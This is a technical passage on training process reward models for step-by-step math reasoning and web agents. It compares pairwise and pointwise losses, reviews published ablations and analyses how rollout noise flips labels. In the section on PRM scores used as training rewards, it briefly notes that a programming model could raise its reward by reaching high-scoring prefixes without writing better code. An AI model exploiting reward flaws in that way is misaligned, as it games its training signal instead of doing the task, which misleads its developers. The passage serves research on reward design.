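As shown earlier, the pairwise loss doesn't change if every score after one prefix rises by the same amount. The small tree has three free constants, one for the first steps, one for the steps after P and one for the steps after R. In general, Bradley–Terry comparisons leave one free constant for each group of steps they link. Comparing P with A would join two of the groups, and comparing R with D would join the third to them. The whole tree would then have one free constant, which a single known value would determine.

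In practice, one network scores all prefixes, so the constants won't be completely arbitrary. A PRM may well give lower scores in a hopeless solution because of what it learned elsewhere. But a same-prefix loss doesn't train it to do so, which causes problems in three situations.

**Both candidates are wrong.** If two bad steps have values of 0.05 and 0.02, the first wins 72% of its decided contests under the rule that discards draws. A step with a value of 0.80 also wins 72% against one with a value of 0.61. Because the win rates are the same, a PRM can fit both pairs by scoring the winner 0.47 and the loser −0.47.

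Allowing ties doesn't solve this because, as the translation raters complained, a tie doesn't record whether both candidates are good or both are bad. The judging prompt in *ARBOR* (2026), which compares whole responses, calls for a tie in either case. The prompt in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which compares single web actions, allows a tie only if neither action is clearly better, so the better of two bad clicks can still win.

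The rejected step in a comparison can also be valid. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 pairs from WebArbiter, a dataset of preferences between web actions. In 30 of them, the rejected action was a valid alternative. The rate was lower in the paper's own dataset, at 12 in 100, but a developer who reads "rejected" as "wrong" would still mislabel those actions.

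**A search must choose between branches.** Suppose a PRM has learned every same-prefix comparison in the tree perfectly, and its scores happen to average zero after each prefix. It then gives A, B and C scores of 1.00, 0.60 and −1.60, and D, E and F scores of 0.90, −0.22 and −0.68. A search that keeps the two highest-scoring steps will keep A and D, but it should keep A and B, because B succeeds 50% of the time and D only 35%. Choosing among finished solutions by their lowest step score has the same problem, because those steps also follow different prefixes.

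**A user needs a threshold.** Suppose the user wants to reject any step with less than a 20% chance of success. In the first case, the steps after each prefix score 0.47 and −0.47, so any cutoff that keeps both steps with success chances of 0.80 and 0.61 also keeps the ones with 0.05 and 0.02. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can't help, because the two prefixes need different corrections. Rollouts from one candidate after each prefix would supply those corrections, but a user who could run rollouts at every step would have less need for a PRM, so the PRM has to learn the level during training.

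### Adding a squared error to the comparisons

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a PRM on both kinds of label and then removed each kind in turn. Their PRM, which they call a value model, is a single extra layer on top of the language model that writes the solutions. The labels came from tree searches on about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. A correct final answer counted as 1 and an incorrect one as −1. Each step's label was the average of the results the search passed back to it.

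In a first phase of training, the value model $V$ learned these averages with a squared error. In a second phase, it learned from same-prefix pairs with the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - [V(x,a^+) - V(x,a^-)]\bigr),$$

which reaches zero once the preferred step leads by the required gap $\gamma$. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The researchers then used the value model to guide a step-by-step search that kept either one or three partial solutions at a time. GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses are harder problem sets from outside the training data.

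| Training of the value model | Partial solutions kept | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 1 | 85.9% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Both losses | 3 | 86.5% | 67.2% | 55.3% | 40.8% |
| Squared error only | 1 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 49.6% | 34.9% |
| Squared error only | 3 | 85.2% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 37.5% |
| Pairwise loss only | 1 | 83.8% | 60.5% | 52.2% | 30.8% |
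| Pairwise loss only | 3 | 82.1% | 56.7% | 45.7% | 28.6% |

With the pairwise loss alone, widening the search from one partial solution to three lowered accuracy on all four sets, by 3.8 points on MATH and 6.5 on GaoKao2023. With both losses, the wider search improved accuracy on all four, as it should. Candidates all share a prefix when the search keeps only one partial solution, but when it keeps three, the value model must also rank what Chen and colleagues call cousins, which are steps at the same depth after different prefixes. The pairwise loss does not train it to do that. The resulting 56.7% on MATH is below the 59.5% that the fully trained language model reached without search.

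Removing the squared error also removes the whole first phase of the value model's training. That may be why the pairwise version usually did worse than the squared-error version even when the search kept only one partial solution, where the level of the scores shouldn't matter. The fall in accuracy as the search widens is better evidence of a missing level, because the model is the same at every width.

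Adding the comparison loss to the squared error still raised accuracy in all eight cases, by between 0.5 and 5.0 points.

### Comparing the steps of one solution

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) built their Process Q-value Model (PQM) on pairs of steps from the same solution. They assume that an ideal solver's next step after a correct partial solution is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and that the solver is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from an incorrect one.

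It follows that step values rise along a run of correct steps. Suppose the solver succeeds 80% of the time if its next step is correct and 10% of the time if it is wrong, and that it takes a correct step 90% of the time. Its chance of success before that step is then

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.73,$$

so a correct step raises it from 0.73 to 0.80. After an error, suppose the solver recovers with its next step only 5% of the time. Its chance is then $0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.135$, and a further wrong step lowers it to 0.10. Writing $Q$ for the log-odds of success, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the correct steps in order, $w_1, \dots, w_m$ for the wrong ones and $Q_0$ for the log-odds before the first step, the full ranking is

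$$Q_{w_m} < \dots < Q_{w_1} \ll Q_0 < Q_{c_1} < \dots < Q_{c_n}.$$

Li and Li checked this by sampling 32 completions per step from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success rates were generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones.

The PQM learns most of this ranking with the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w} e^{Q_w + \zeta}},$$

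where $c_0$ stands for the start of the solution. Each fraction is the probability that a correct step wins a contest against all the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. This extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two contestants. The gap term $\zeta$ gives every wrong step a head start, so the PQM must score wrong steps lower to keep the loss small. With only one correct and one wrong step in a contest, the term would be $-\log\sigma(Q_c - Q_w - \zeta)$.

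Li and Li set $Q_0$ to 0 for every problem, so raising all the scores in a solution changes the loss, unlike with same-prefix pairs. Because this zero point is the same for easy and hard problems, a PQM score measures progress since the start, not the probability of success.

The PQM and the cross-entropy PRM were both trained on the existing Math-Shepherd labels, which mark each step as correct or wrong, so only the loss differed. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each PRM picks one of 128 solutions.

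| Model that wrote the solutions | One random solution | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 0 | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 36.4% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 39.8% | 46.6% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The paper highlights a gain of 11.6 points on Llama's solutions with $\zeta = 2$. At that setting, the PQM did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the other two models' solutions. With $\zeta = 4$, it beat cross-entropy on all three, by 2.0 to 8.0 points. Without the gap term, it fell well behind on two of them, although that version trained on about a tenth less data. Much of the improvement therefore came from pushing the scores of correct and wrong steps far apart, and turning labels into comparisons was not enough by itself.

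Ranking the wrong steps among themselves, as the theorem suggests, lowered accuracy on the Llama solutions from 48.2% to 46.0% in a matched test with $\zeta = 4$. Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it, so the order of those steps is unreliable.

The PQM also worked in a search across branches. Keeping eight partial solutions at a time, it solved 31.6% of the problems with a small Llama model and 29.2% with Eurus-7b-sft, compared with 26.4% and 24.2% for cross-entropy. These results fit the argument about free constants, since within-solution comparisons link a step to its prefix and the fixed $Q_0$ determines what those comparisons leave free.

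It is harder to set a score cutoff that separates correct steps from wrong ones. In one solution of $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, the first error comes at step 4. The cross-entropy PRM's probability fell only from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, and a cutoff of 0.50 would have caught nothing until step 6. The PQM's score, converted to a probability, fell from 0.48 to 0.004 at the same step. But across two other solutions to the same equation, the PQM gave a wrong expansion a higher raw score (−1.28) than a correct final step (−1.41), so no single cutoff could accept the correct step and reject the wrong one.

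### Keeping a score anchor for agents

Same-prefix pairs are a natural choice for web agents because a page offers several possible actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a reward model on pairs of actions from the same page and tests it on WebPRMBench, where each item has one preferred action and four rejected ones. A reward model could add a different constant to its scores on every page and still get a perfect result on this benchmark, so good results don't show that it can tell a promising page from a dead end.

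One remedy is to train on comparisons and scores together. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, did this with within-solution pairs. If $e_t$ is the PRM's predicted value for step $t$ minus its label, their loss averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e_t^2 + \beta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})^2.$$

The first term keeps the PRM's predictions near the right overall level. The second penalizes errors that change from one step to the next, which make a PRM misjudge progress. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Leaving the page seems to take the agent away from its goal, but it is necessary.

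On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter agent guided by this PRM completed 76.0% of 100 tasks in the widest search, compared with 54.5% for a PRM trained only on values. On BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the two scored 89.8 and 89.1. The two PRMs got their labels in different ways, so the WebShop gap can't all be attributed to the difference term. But removing only that term lowered performance with every sampling method Xi and colleagues tried.

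A related design for reasoning models, the process advantage verifier, adds a measure of progress to the step's value. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes the reward as the value of a step for the model being trained plus the improvement over the previous step for a second, reference model.

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combines scores with same-prefix comparisons for agents that search the web and run code. Its PRM writes an analysis of a step and then predicts the step's information gain, which is the change in the success rate of rollouts from before the step to after it. Training gives the PRM one reward for predicting the gain accurately and another for scoring the better of two candidates higher. The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen3-32B agent when the PRM picks each next step from four candidates. FRAMES and GAIA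 are question sets that require searching for information.

| Reward for the PRM | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 57.0% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Comparison only | 58.7% | 41.9% | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| Both | 60.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% | 46.2% |

Giving less weight to pairs with a small label margin raised the average to 47.2%. Combining scores and comparisons worked better on average than using either alone, but slightly worse than scores alone on GAIA level 2. Comparisons alone did worst, and their lack of an absolute score can't explain this, because all four candidates share a prefix.

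Information gain has a meaningful zero, since a negative value means the step made success less likely. Information gain alone isn't enough to decide which branch to keep, though. In the small tree, D has a higher gain than B but a lower chance of success.

The level of a PRM's scores matters again when they become rewards for training an agent. Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose to reward their programming model with a mixture of its test results and the discounted average of its step scores. If the PRM was trained only on same-prefix pairs, that average includes the constants that those pairs leave undetermined for each prefix. The model can then get a higher reward by reaching prefixes that happen to have high constants, without writing better code.

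*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) explains that GiGPO, a method for training agents over many turns, avoids this by comparing actions only within groups that start from identical states. Any constant shared by a group cancels out, and a separate term still rewards the success of the whole attempt. *FaithMed* (2026) applies the same grouping to medical reasoning. It scores each step against a rubric and normalizes the scores among steps with similar contexts, so a step gets credit for meeting the rubric better than the alternatives.

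## Experiments that train on step scores and step comparisons side by side

A fair test trains two PRMs on the same steps, one on scores and one on comparisons, and then evaluates both on the same task. Few published tests do all of this. Chen and colleagues' ablation, for example, removed a whole phase of training along with the scores. The tests below come closer, but their results disagree. The PRM trained on comparisons did about six points worse in one test and almost six points better in another, although both tests measured how well PRMs tell correct steps from wrong ones.

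### Classifying single steps

Luo and colleagues used tree searches on 12,000 MATH problems to collect 1.5 million step labels, each based on eight rollouts. They trained one PRM on soft labels, one on hard labels and one on pairs of steps with the same prefix. On a small test set they built with steps from other MATH problems, the PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 64.2% for the one trained on pairs and 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels.

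The soft-label and hard-label versions used the same loss, so the 6.8-point gap between them comes from the labels. Only the soft labels keep the size of a step's value. Pairs beat hard labels by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on a small test set.

Luo and colleagues trained on pairs with softened targets instead of labels that only marked the better step, so the PRM could learn how far apart two steps were. But classifying steps with a single cutoff also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which a PRM doesn't learn from pairs of steps that share a prefix. The test didn't measure which PRM better ranked the candidate steps after one prefix.

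### Turning search values into pairs

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose to train on pairs even though they had a numerical value for every step. Their system solves competition problems with small language models and a tree search. As in Chen and colleagues' search, a step's value is the average of the results passed back to it, each +1 or −1.

The researchers argue that step values estimated from rollouts are too imprecise to be training targets, even after many rollouts. It is hard to rank correct steps against each other, or wrong steps against each other, and even human experts do so inconsistently. But the values are accurate enough to separate promising steps from bad ones.

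The search is small enough to make the worry reasonable. In the standard setting, it ran 16 rollouts per problem and considered eight candidates for each step. If the rollouts were spread evenly, each possible first step would get two, so its value could only be −1, 0 or 1. Steps deeper in the tree would get even fewer rollouts.

Li and Li also had trouble with search values, which they took from a different kind of tree search. They trained PRMs with squared error on either those values or hard labels, and had each PRM choose among 128 solutions to every MATH problem. On solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the PRM trained on search values reached 27.0% and the one trained on hard labels reached 38.4%. But on solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the PRM trained on search values did better, at 41.4% against 38.0%.

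Guan and colleagues make pairs from the two candidates with the highest values after a prefix and the two with the lowest. The high ones must lead to a correct final answer and the low ones to a wrong answer. Matching each high candidate with each low one gives four pairs, and they train the PRM on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. If steps A and B from the earlier example were the two highest, they would not be paired, so the training data would not include their near-tie.

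For the last step, the researchers drop the shared-prefix requirement, because identical reasoning rarely ends in different answers. They instead pair whole correct solutions with whole incorrect solutions to the same problem.

For comparison, they trained a second PRM to predict the values directly, using a squared-error loss. They call it a PQM, but it is unrelated to Li and Li's model of the same name. Both PRMs had the same architecture and training settings and learned from the same problems. Each then guided a tree search with the same solution-writing model.

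| Problem set | Trained on values | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| College Math | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5% | 80.5% |

Training on pairs did slightly better on all seven test sets. The gap is one problem out of 30 on AIME and six out of 500 on MATH. The lack of an absolute score level did little harm here, probably because the search mostly chooses among candidates with the same prefix. The last-step pairs also trained the PRM to compare finished solutions, which the search sometimes has to choose among.

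The ablation doesn't show that comparing steps caused the improvement, because the pairs contain only the clearest cases, while the PRM trained on scores also had to fit the values in the middle. A PRM trained on scores for only the selected steps might have done equally well, but the ablation doesn't include one.

Lee and colleagues ran a small test with that control. They collected search values, based on eight rollouts, for steps in 1,000 competition problems. They trained one scorer on pairs of steps with the same loss as Guan and colleagues, and another to predict the values by regression, using only steps that appeared in the pairs. Both scorers used a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model to represent the text, with either a linear layer or a small neural network on top. The scorers then guided a tree search on 100 test problems.

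Out of 100 problems, the search with the linear layer solved 16 using pairs and 15 using values, while the search with the small network solved 13 and 10. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of three to four points, and Lee and colleagues ran each search only once. The search was also very short, with two iterations and four new steps at a time. An advantage as small as the one in *rStar-Math* would not be detectable in this test, so it remains unclear how much of that advantage came from comparing steps and how much from selecting clear cases.

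### Accepting fewer wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turned to pairs because existing PRMs accept too many wrong steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in step-by-step solutions, the open model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts about 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. The researchers attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, and a PRM trained on such data with cross-entropy learns to favor the label "correct". GenPRM-7B doesn't have this bias. It rejects 74% of the wrong steps, but also 48% of the correct ones.

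PRISM starts with about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K, each with one correct and one wrong step after the same prefix. It then creates harder pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong continuation of the current prefix. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is correct but premature if it is written down before simplifying. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels. Some of the added labels may be wrong, because two independent calculations can often be done in either order.

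PRISM also orders the pairs by difficulty, using the model gap. Training begins with pairs in which the PRM already scores the correct step at least 0.5 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moves on to smaller gaps, down to 0.1. The researchers discard pairs that the PRM ranks in the opposite order to their labels, because they consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. Only 12,000 of the original pairs and 132,000 of the larger set remain. The discarded pairs may include many flipped labels, but they also include cases where the label is right and the PRM scores the wrong step higher, which is the fault that PRISM is supposed to correct.

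The table shows results on PRMBench for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after further training. PRMScore is the benchmark's overall score.

| Further training | Pairs or equivalent data | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise | 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise, ordered by difficulty | 12,000 | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
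| Pointwise, with premature steps | 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM (pairwise, with premature steps, ordered by difficulty) | 132,000 | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

PRISM accepts 20 percentage points fewer wrong steps than the pointwise version trained on the larger dataset, but the two differ in training order as well as in the loss. Ordering made little difference with 12,000 pairs, and the table has no result for the larger dataset without ordering. The plain pairwise version can't be compared cleanly with the pointwise one either, because it was trained on far less data.

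In a better-matched test, reported in an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues trained the same PRM with each loss on identical steps. It accepted 67.3% of wrong steps after pointwise training and 61.8% after pairwise training. This 5.5-point difference is due to the loss alone. Balancing the labels can't explain it, because each version was trained on the same correct and wrong steps.

A PRM can also accept fewer wrong steps by giving every step a lower score, and the appendix doesn't report how many correct steps each version rejected. In the main table, plain pairwise training rejected 1.1 points more correct steps than pointwise training but accepted 5.9 points fewer wrong ones, which suggests that lower scores overall don't fully explain the difference. The researchers also varied the cutoff and found that PRISM offered a better trade-off between the two errors than the original PRM.

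PRISM still makes more mistakes in total than the original PRM. The published rates imply that about 86% of the steps in PRMBench are correct, so out of every 100 steps, PRISM catches about three more wrong ones but rejects about seven more correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues accept this trade because they consider a false positive, meaning a wrong step or solution that the PRM accepts, much more harmful than a false negative. Suppose a developer samples many solutions and picks one that a verifier accepts. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. With enough samples, the probability of picking a correct solution approaches

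$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this equals 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If $\alpha$ is above zero, more sampling can't raise it above a fixed limit.

However, false negatives also lower the ceiling once there are any false positives. If $p = 0.5$ and, purely for illustration, we treat the step-level rates in the table as rates for whole solutions, the ceiling is 58% for the original PRM and 65% for PRISM, so the trade is worthwhile in this example. PRISM's ceiling would have been 67% if it had rejected no more correct solutions than the original did.

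Results were mixed when the PRM provided rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. With PRISM instead of the original PRM, the model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K, from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH and from 3.6% to 9.6% on AMC. It fell from 6.3% to 5.9% on Minerva and from 5.0% to 4.0% on an Olympiad set, and it stayed at zero on AIME. This experiment had no pointwise version trained on the same data, so it can't separate the effect of comparisons from the rest of the recipe.

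PRISM didn't clearly improve results on ProcessBench either. Compared with the original PRM, its F1 score, which balances finding the first error against recognizing fully correct solutions, rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, PRISM found the first error more often (58.5% against 54.6%) but recognized far fewer of the correct solutions (72.6% against 85.5%).

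### Finding an error and choosing a solution

An experiment in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* shows that the same comparisons can help with one task and hurt with another. The researchers took 80,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM with cross-entropy, with squared error, and with Li and Li's ranking loss, which compares steps within one solution. They did this once with labels from eight rollouts per step and once with their own labels, which take less compute and measure how much a step raises a language model's probability of the correct answer relative to some wrong answers.

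| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Best of 8 solutions, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Cross-entropy | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| Rollouts | Squared error | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4% |
| Rollouts | Ranking | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0% |
| Change in probability | Cross-entropy | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
| Change in probability | Squared error | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2% |
| Change in probability | Ranking | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2% |

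With rollout labels, the ranking loss beat cross-entropy by 10.2 points on ProcessBench but was slightly worse at choosing one of eight solutions. This makes sense because finding the first error depends on where a PRM's scores fall within a solution, which the ranking loss trains directly. Choosing a solution requires comparing scores across solutions, which the loss trains only indirectly, through the fixed zero point at the start.

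With the other labels, the choice of loss mattered much less on ProcessBench, and ranking came last on the remaining two measures. On PRMBench, switching labels raised the score by 11 to 20 points, more than any change of loss. A developer with noisy rollout labels may therefore gain more from better labels than from a different loss.

Li and Li's own results look more favorable to ranking, partly because their PRMs usually had more solutions to choose from. With 128 solutions and a required gap of 4, ranking beat cross-entropy on all three models' solutions. The table shows how the same PRMs did with only eight solutions.

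| Model that wrote the solutions | Cross-entropy, best of 8 | Ranking, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.6% | 47.2% |

Here ranking was slightly behind cross-entropy on one model's solutions and ahead on the other two. On Llama's solutions, cross-entropy did worse with more solutions to choose from, falling from 43.6% with eight to 39.8% with 128. False positives could cause this, since each additional wrong solution is another one the PRM might score too highly. A test with only eight solutions may miss much of the benefit of rejecting wrong steps more reliably.

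### Why the results disagree

The table lists the tests by how they used the PRM. The last column shows which method did better and by how many percentage points, or F1 points for ProcessBench.

| Test | Score labels | Steps compared | Job | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Soft | Same prefix | Classify steps | Scores, by 5.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | Hard | Same prefix | Classify steps | Comparisons, by 0.9 |
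| Agrawal and colleagues, identical steps | Correct or wrong | Same prefix | Reject wrong steps | Comparisons, by 5.5 |
| *Efficient Process Reward Modeling*, cross-entropy | Rollouts | Within a solution | Find the first error | Comparisons, by 10.2 |
| *Efficient Process Reward Modeling*, cross-entropy | Rollouts | Within a solution | Choose one of 8 solutions | Scores, by 1.4 |
| Li and Li, cross-entropy | Hard | Within a solution | Choose one of 128 solutions | Comparisons, by 2.0 to 8.0 |
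| Guan and colleagues | Search values | Same prefix, extremes only | Guide a tree search | Comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Search values | Same prefix | Guide a tree search | Comparisons, by 1 and 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Search values | Same prefix | Search three branches at once | Scores, by 3.1 to 8.9 |

Scores did better than comparisons in three rows. In each, the labels were numerical estimates and the job required comparing steps or solutions that don't share a prefix. Numerical labels contain information about the level that binary labels mostly lose, and these jobs use that information. When the labels were binary or the PRM mainly chose between continuations of one prefix, comparisons did at least as well. This pattern comes from only nine results, and several of the differences are small enough to be chance.

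Agrawal and colleagues' result seems to be an exception to the idea that comparisons are bad for classification, since PRMBench also applies one cutoff to steps with different prefixes. The difference in starting models probably explains it. Luo and colleagues trained their PRMs from ordinary language models, so those trained on pairs had to learn everything from them. Agrawal and colleagues used pairs only to adjust a finished PRM, which had already learned a level for its scores. Their score labels were also binary, so their pointwise version lacked the advantage that soft labels gave in Luo and colleagues' test.

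Label imbalance also matters, but probably less than Agrawal and colleagues suggest. Each of their pairs contains one correct and one wrong step, so the labels are balanced. When they trained pointwise on those same steps, the share of wrong steps accepted fell by only 2.1 points, compared with 7.6 for pairwise training. A developer who balances the labels but doesn't train on comparisons can therefore miss most of the improvement.

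Comparisons also need several candidates that share a prefix, and many datasets have few of these. PRM800K has about 800,000 step labels but yielded only 26,000 pairs, which involve at most 7% of those labels. Tree searches supply many more pairs because they try several continuations of each prefix. But *rStar-Math* used only eight candidates per step, while in Lee and colleagues' test on whole responses, training on differences didn't reliably win until there were 64 responses per prompt. None of the step-level tests varied the number of candidates while keeping the total number of labels fixed, so they don't show whether it is better to label more prefixes or more candidates per prefix.

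## Why pairs of nearly equal steps are often labelled the wrong way round

In the running example, step A has a true value of 0.60 and step B has 0.50, and A came out ahead when the developer ran eight rollouts from each. If the developer repeated the comparison, the chance of B coming out ahead would depend on the gap between the true values and the number of rollouts.

### The chance of a flipped label

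A rollout from a step of value $p$ succeeds with probability $p$, so a single result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $k$ independent rollouts has variance $p(1-p)/k$. For two steps with values $p$ and $q$, the variances add:

$$s^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p - \hat q) = \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{k}.$$

The label flips when the estimated difference has the wrong sign. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, then

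$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|p-q|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This counts half of all ties as flips, which is right if the developer settles ties by tossing a coin. For A and B with eight rollouts, $s$ is $\sqrt{(0.24+0.25)/8} = 0.247$, about two and a half times the true difference, and the formula gives 34%.

With so few rollouts, it is easy to work out the exact probabilities too. Writing $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the numbers of successes,

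$$P(\text{B wins}) = \sum_{i=0}^{7} P(S_A = i)\,P(S_B > i),$$

and both factors come from the binomial distribution.

| Pair | True difference | Correct | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 56.3% | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| B and C | 0.40 | 94.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| A and C | 0.50 | 98.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Even after a developer discards the ties, 31% of the remaining A–B labels have the wrong winner, compared with 0.4% of those for A and C.

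Whether a pair is a near-tie depends on the steps' true values as well as the difference between them. Success rates near 0 or 1 fluctuate less than those near 0.50, so the formula gives a flip rate of only 25% for steps with values of 0.95 and 0.85, although they are also 0.10 apart.

### How many rollouts it takes

Solving the same formula for $k$ gives the number of rollouts that each step needs:

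$$k \approx z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2},$$

with $z = 1.645$ for a flip rate of 5%. The squared difference in the denominator makes near-ties expensive. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the cost.

| Values of the two steps | True difference | Rollouts per step for 5% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 133 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 539 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.10 | 48 |
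| 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.02 | 393 |

In practice, steps get far fewer rollouts than A and B would need to be ordered reliably. The Math-Shepherd team and Luo and colleagues used eight per step, and *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) uses 16 by default. With 16 rollouts per step, A and B would still have a flip rate of about 28%. Reducing it to 5% would take 266 rollouts for this pair alone, enough to label 33 steps with eight rollouts each.

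A developer can save some rollouts by varying the number per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) starts with a few rollouts per step and adds more where the success rate is still uncertain. For comparison labels, it would make more sense to add them where the difference between two steps' success rates is uncertain. A and C need only a handful of rollouts to compare, even though A's own success rate is still very uncertain at that point. But A and B need many rollouts under any allocation rule, and many pairs in a search tree may be even closer.

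### Large observed gaps are partly luck

Keeping only the pairs with a large label margin removes many flipped labels, but it also selects the pairs in which chance exaggerated the difference between the steps.

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs exactly like A and B, each with eight rollouts per step, and the developer keeps only those with a label margin of at least 0.375, a difference of three successes. About 24% of the pairs pass. The filter reduces the share of flipped labels from 31% to 20%, but the average label margin of the remaining pairs is 0.45, more than four times the true difference of 0.10.

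The problem gets worse when the developer pairs the steps with the highest and lowest estimates from a larger group. If eight candidate steps all have a true value of 0.50 and the developer runs eight rollouts from each, the highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average and the lowest about 0.25. The two steps then appear to differ by half the scale, even though they are equally good.

Guan and colleagues take their pairs from such extremes, with even fewer rollouts. They also check the final answers, but steps with a value of 0.50 will often pass that check by chance. Real candidates differ, so the true gaps in their data won't be zero, but they are probably smaller than the gaps between the search values.

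A low threshold offers little protection against mislabelling. *ATLaS* (2025), a paper on training agents on selected steps, describes a rule that counts a step as critical if a difference between estimated values exceeds 0.1. If each estimate came from eight pass-or-fail rollouts, a single lucky success would raise it by 0.125, which is enough to exceed that threshold.

The cleanest remedy is to select pairs with one batch of rollouts and measure their margins with a second. Luck in the first batch doesn't carry over, so the second estimate is unbiased. A cheaper option is to shrink the observed gaps. If the true differences in a dataset follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate of a true difference is

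$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{observed difference}.$$

For pairs like A and B, $s$ is about 0.25. If $\tau$ were also 0.25, an observed gap of 0.50 would shrink to an estimated true gap of 0.25. Shrinking keeps the two steps in the same order, so it corrects the size of a margin but can't fix a flipped label.

### What annotators do with close calls

People also have trouble with close pairs, although they don't judge steps by counting rollouts. The best-documented data on this concern whole responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of responses to a prompt. They first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which gave a number from −3 to 3.

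Annotators could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Their only alternative to picking a winner was to answer that neither response was valid, for pairs so bad that choosing between them was pointless.

To clean the data, the researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three judgments and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped another 22% because the result was zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

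Agreement was 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after the first two filters and 0.878 at the end, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

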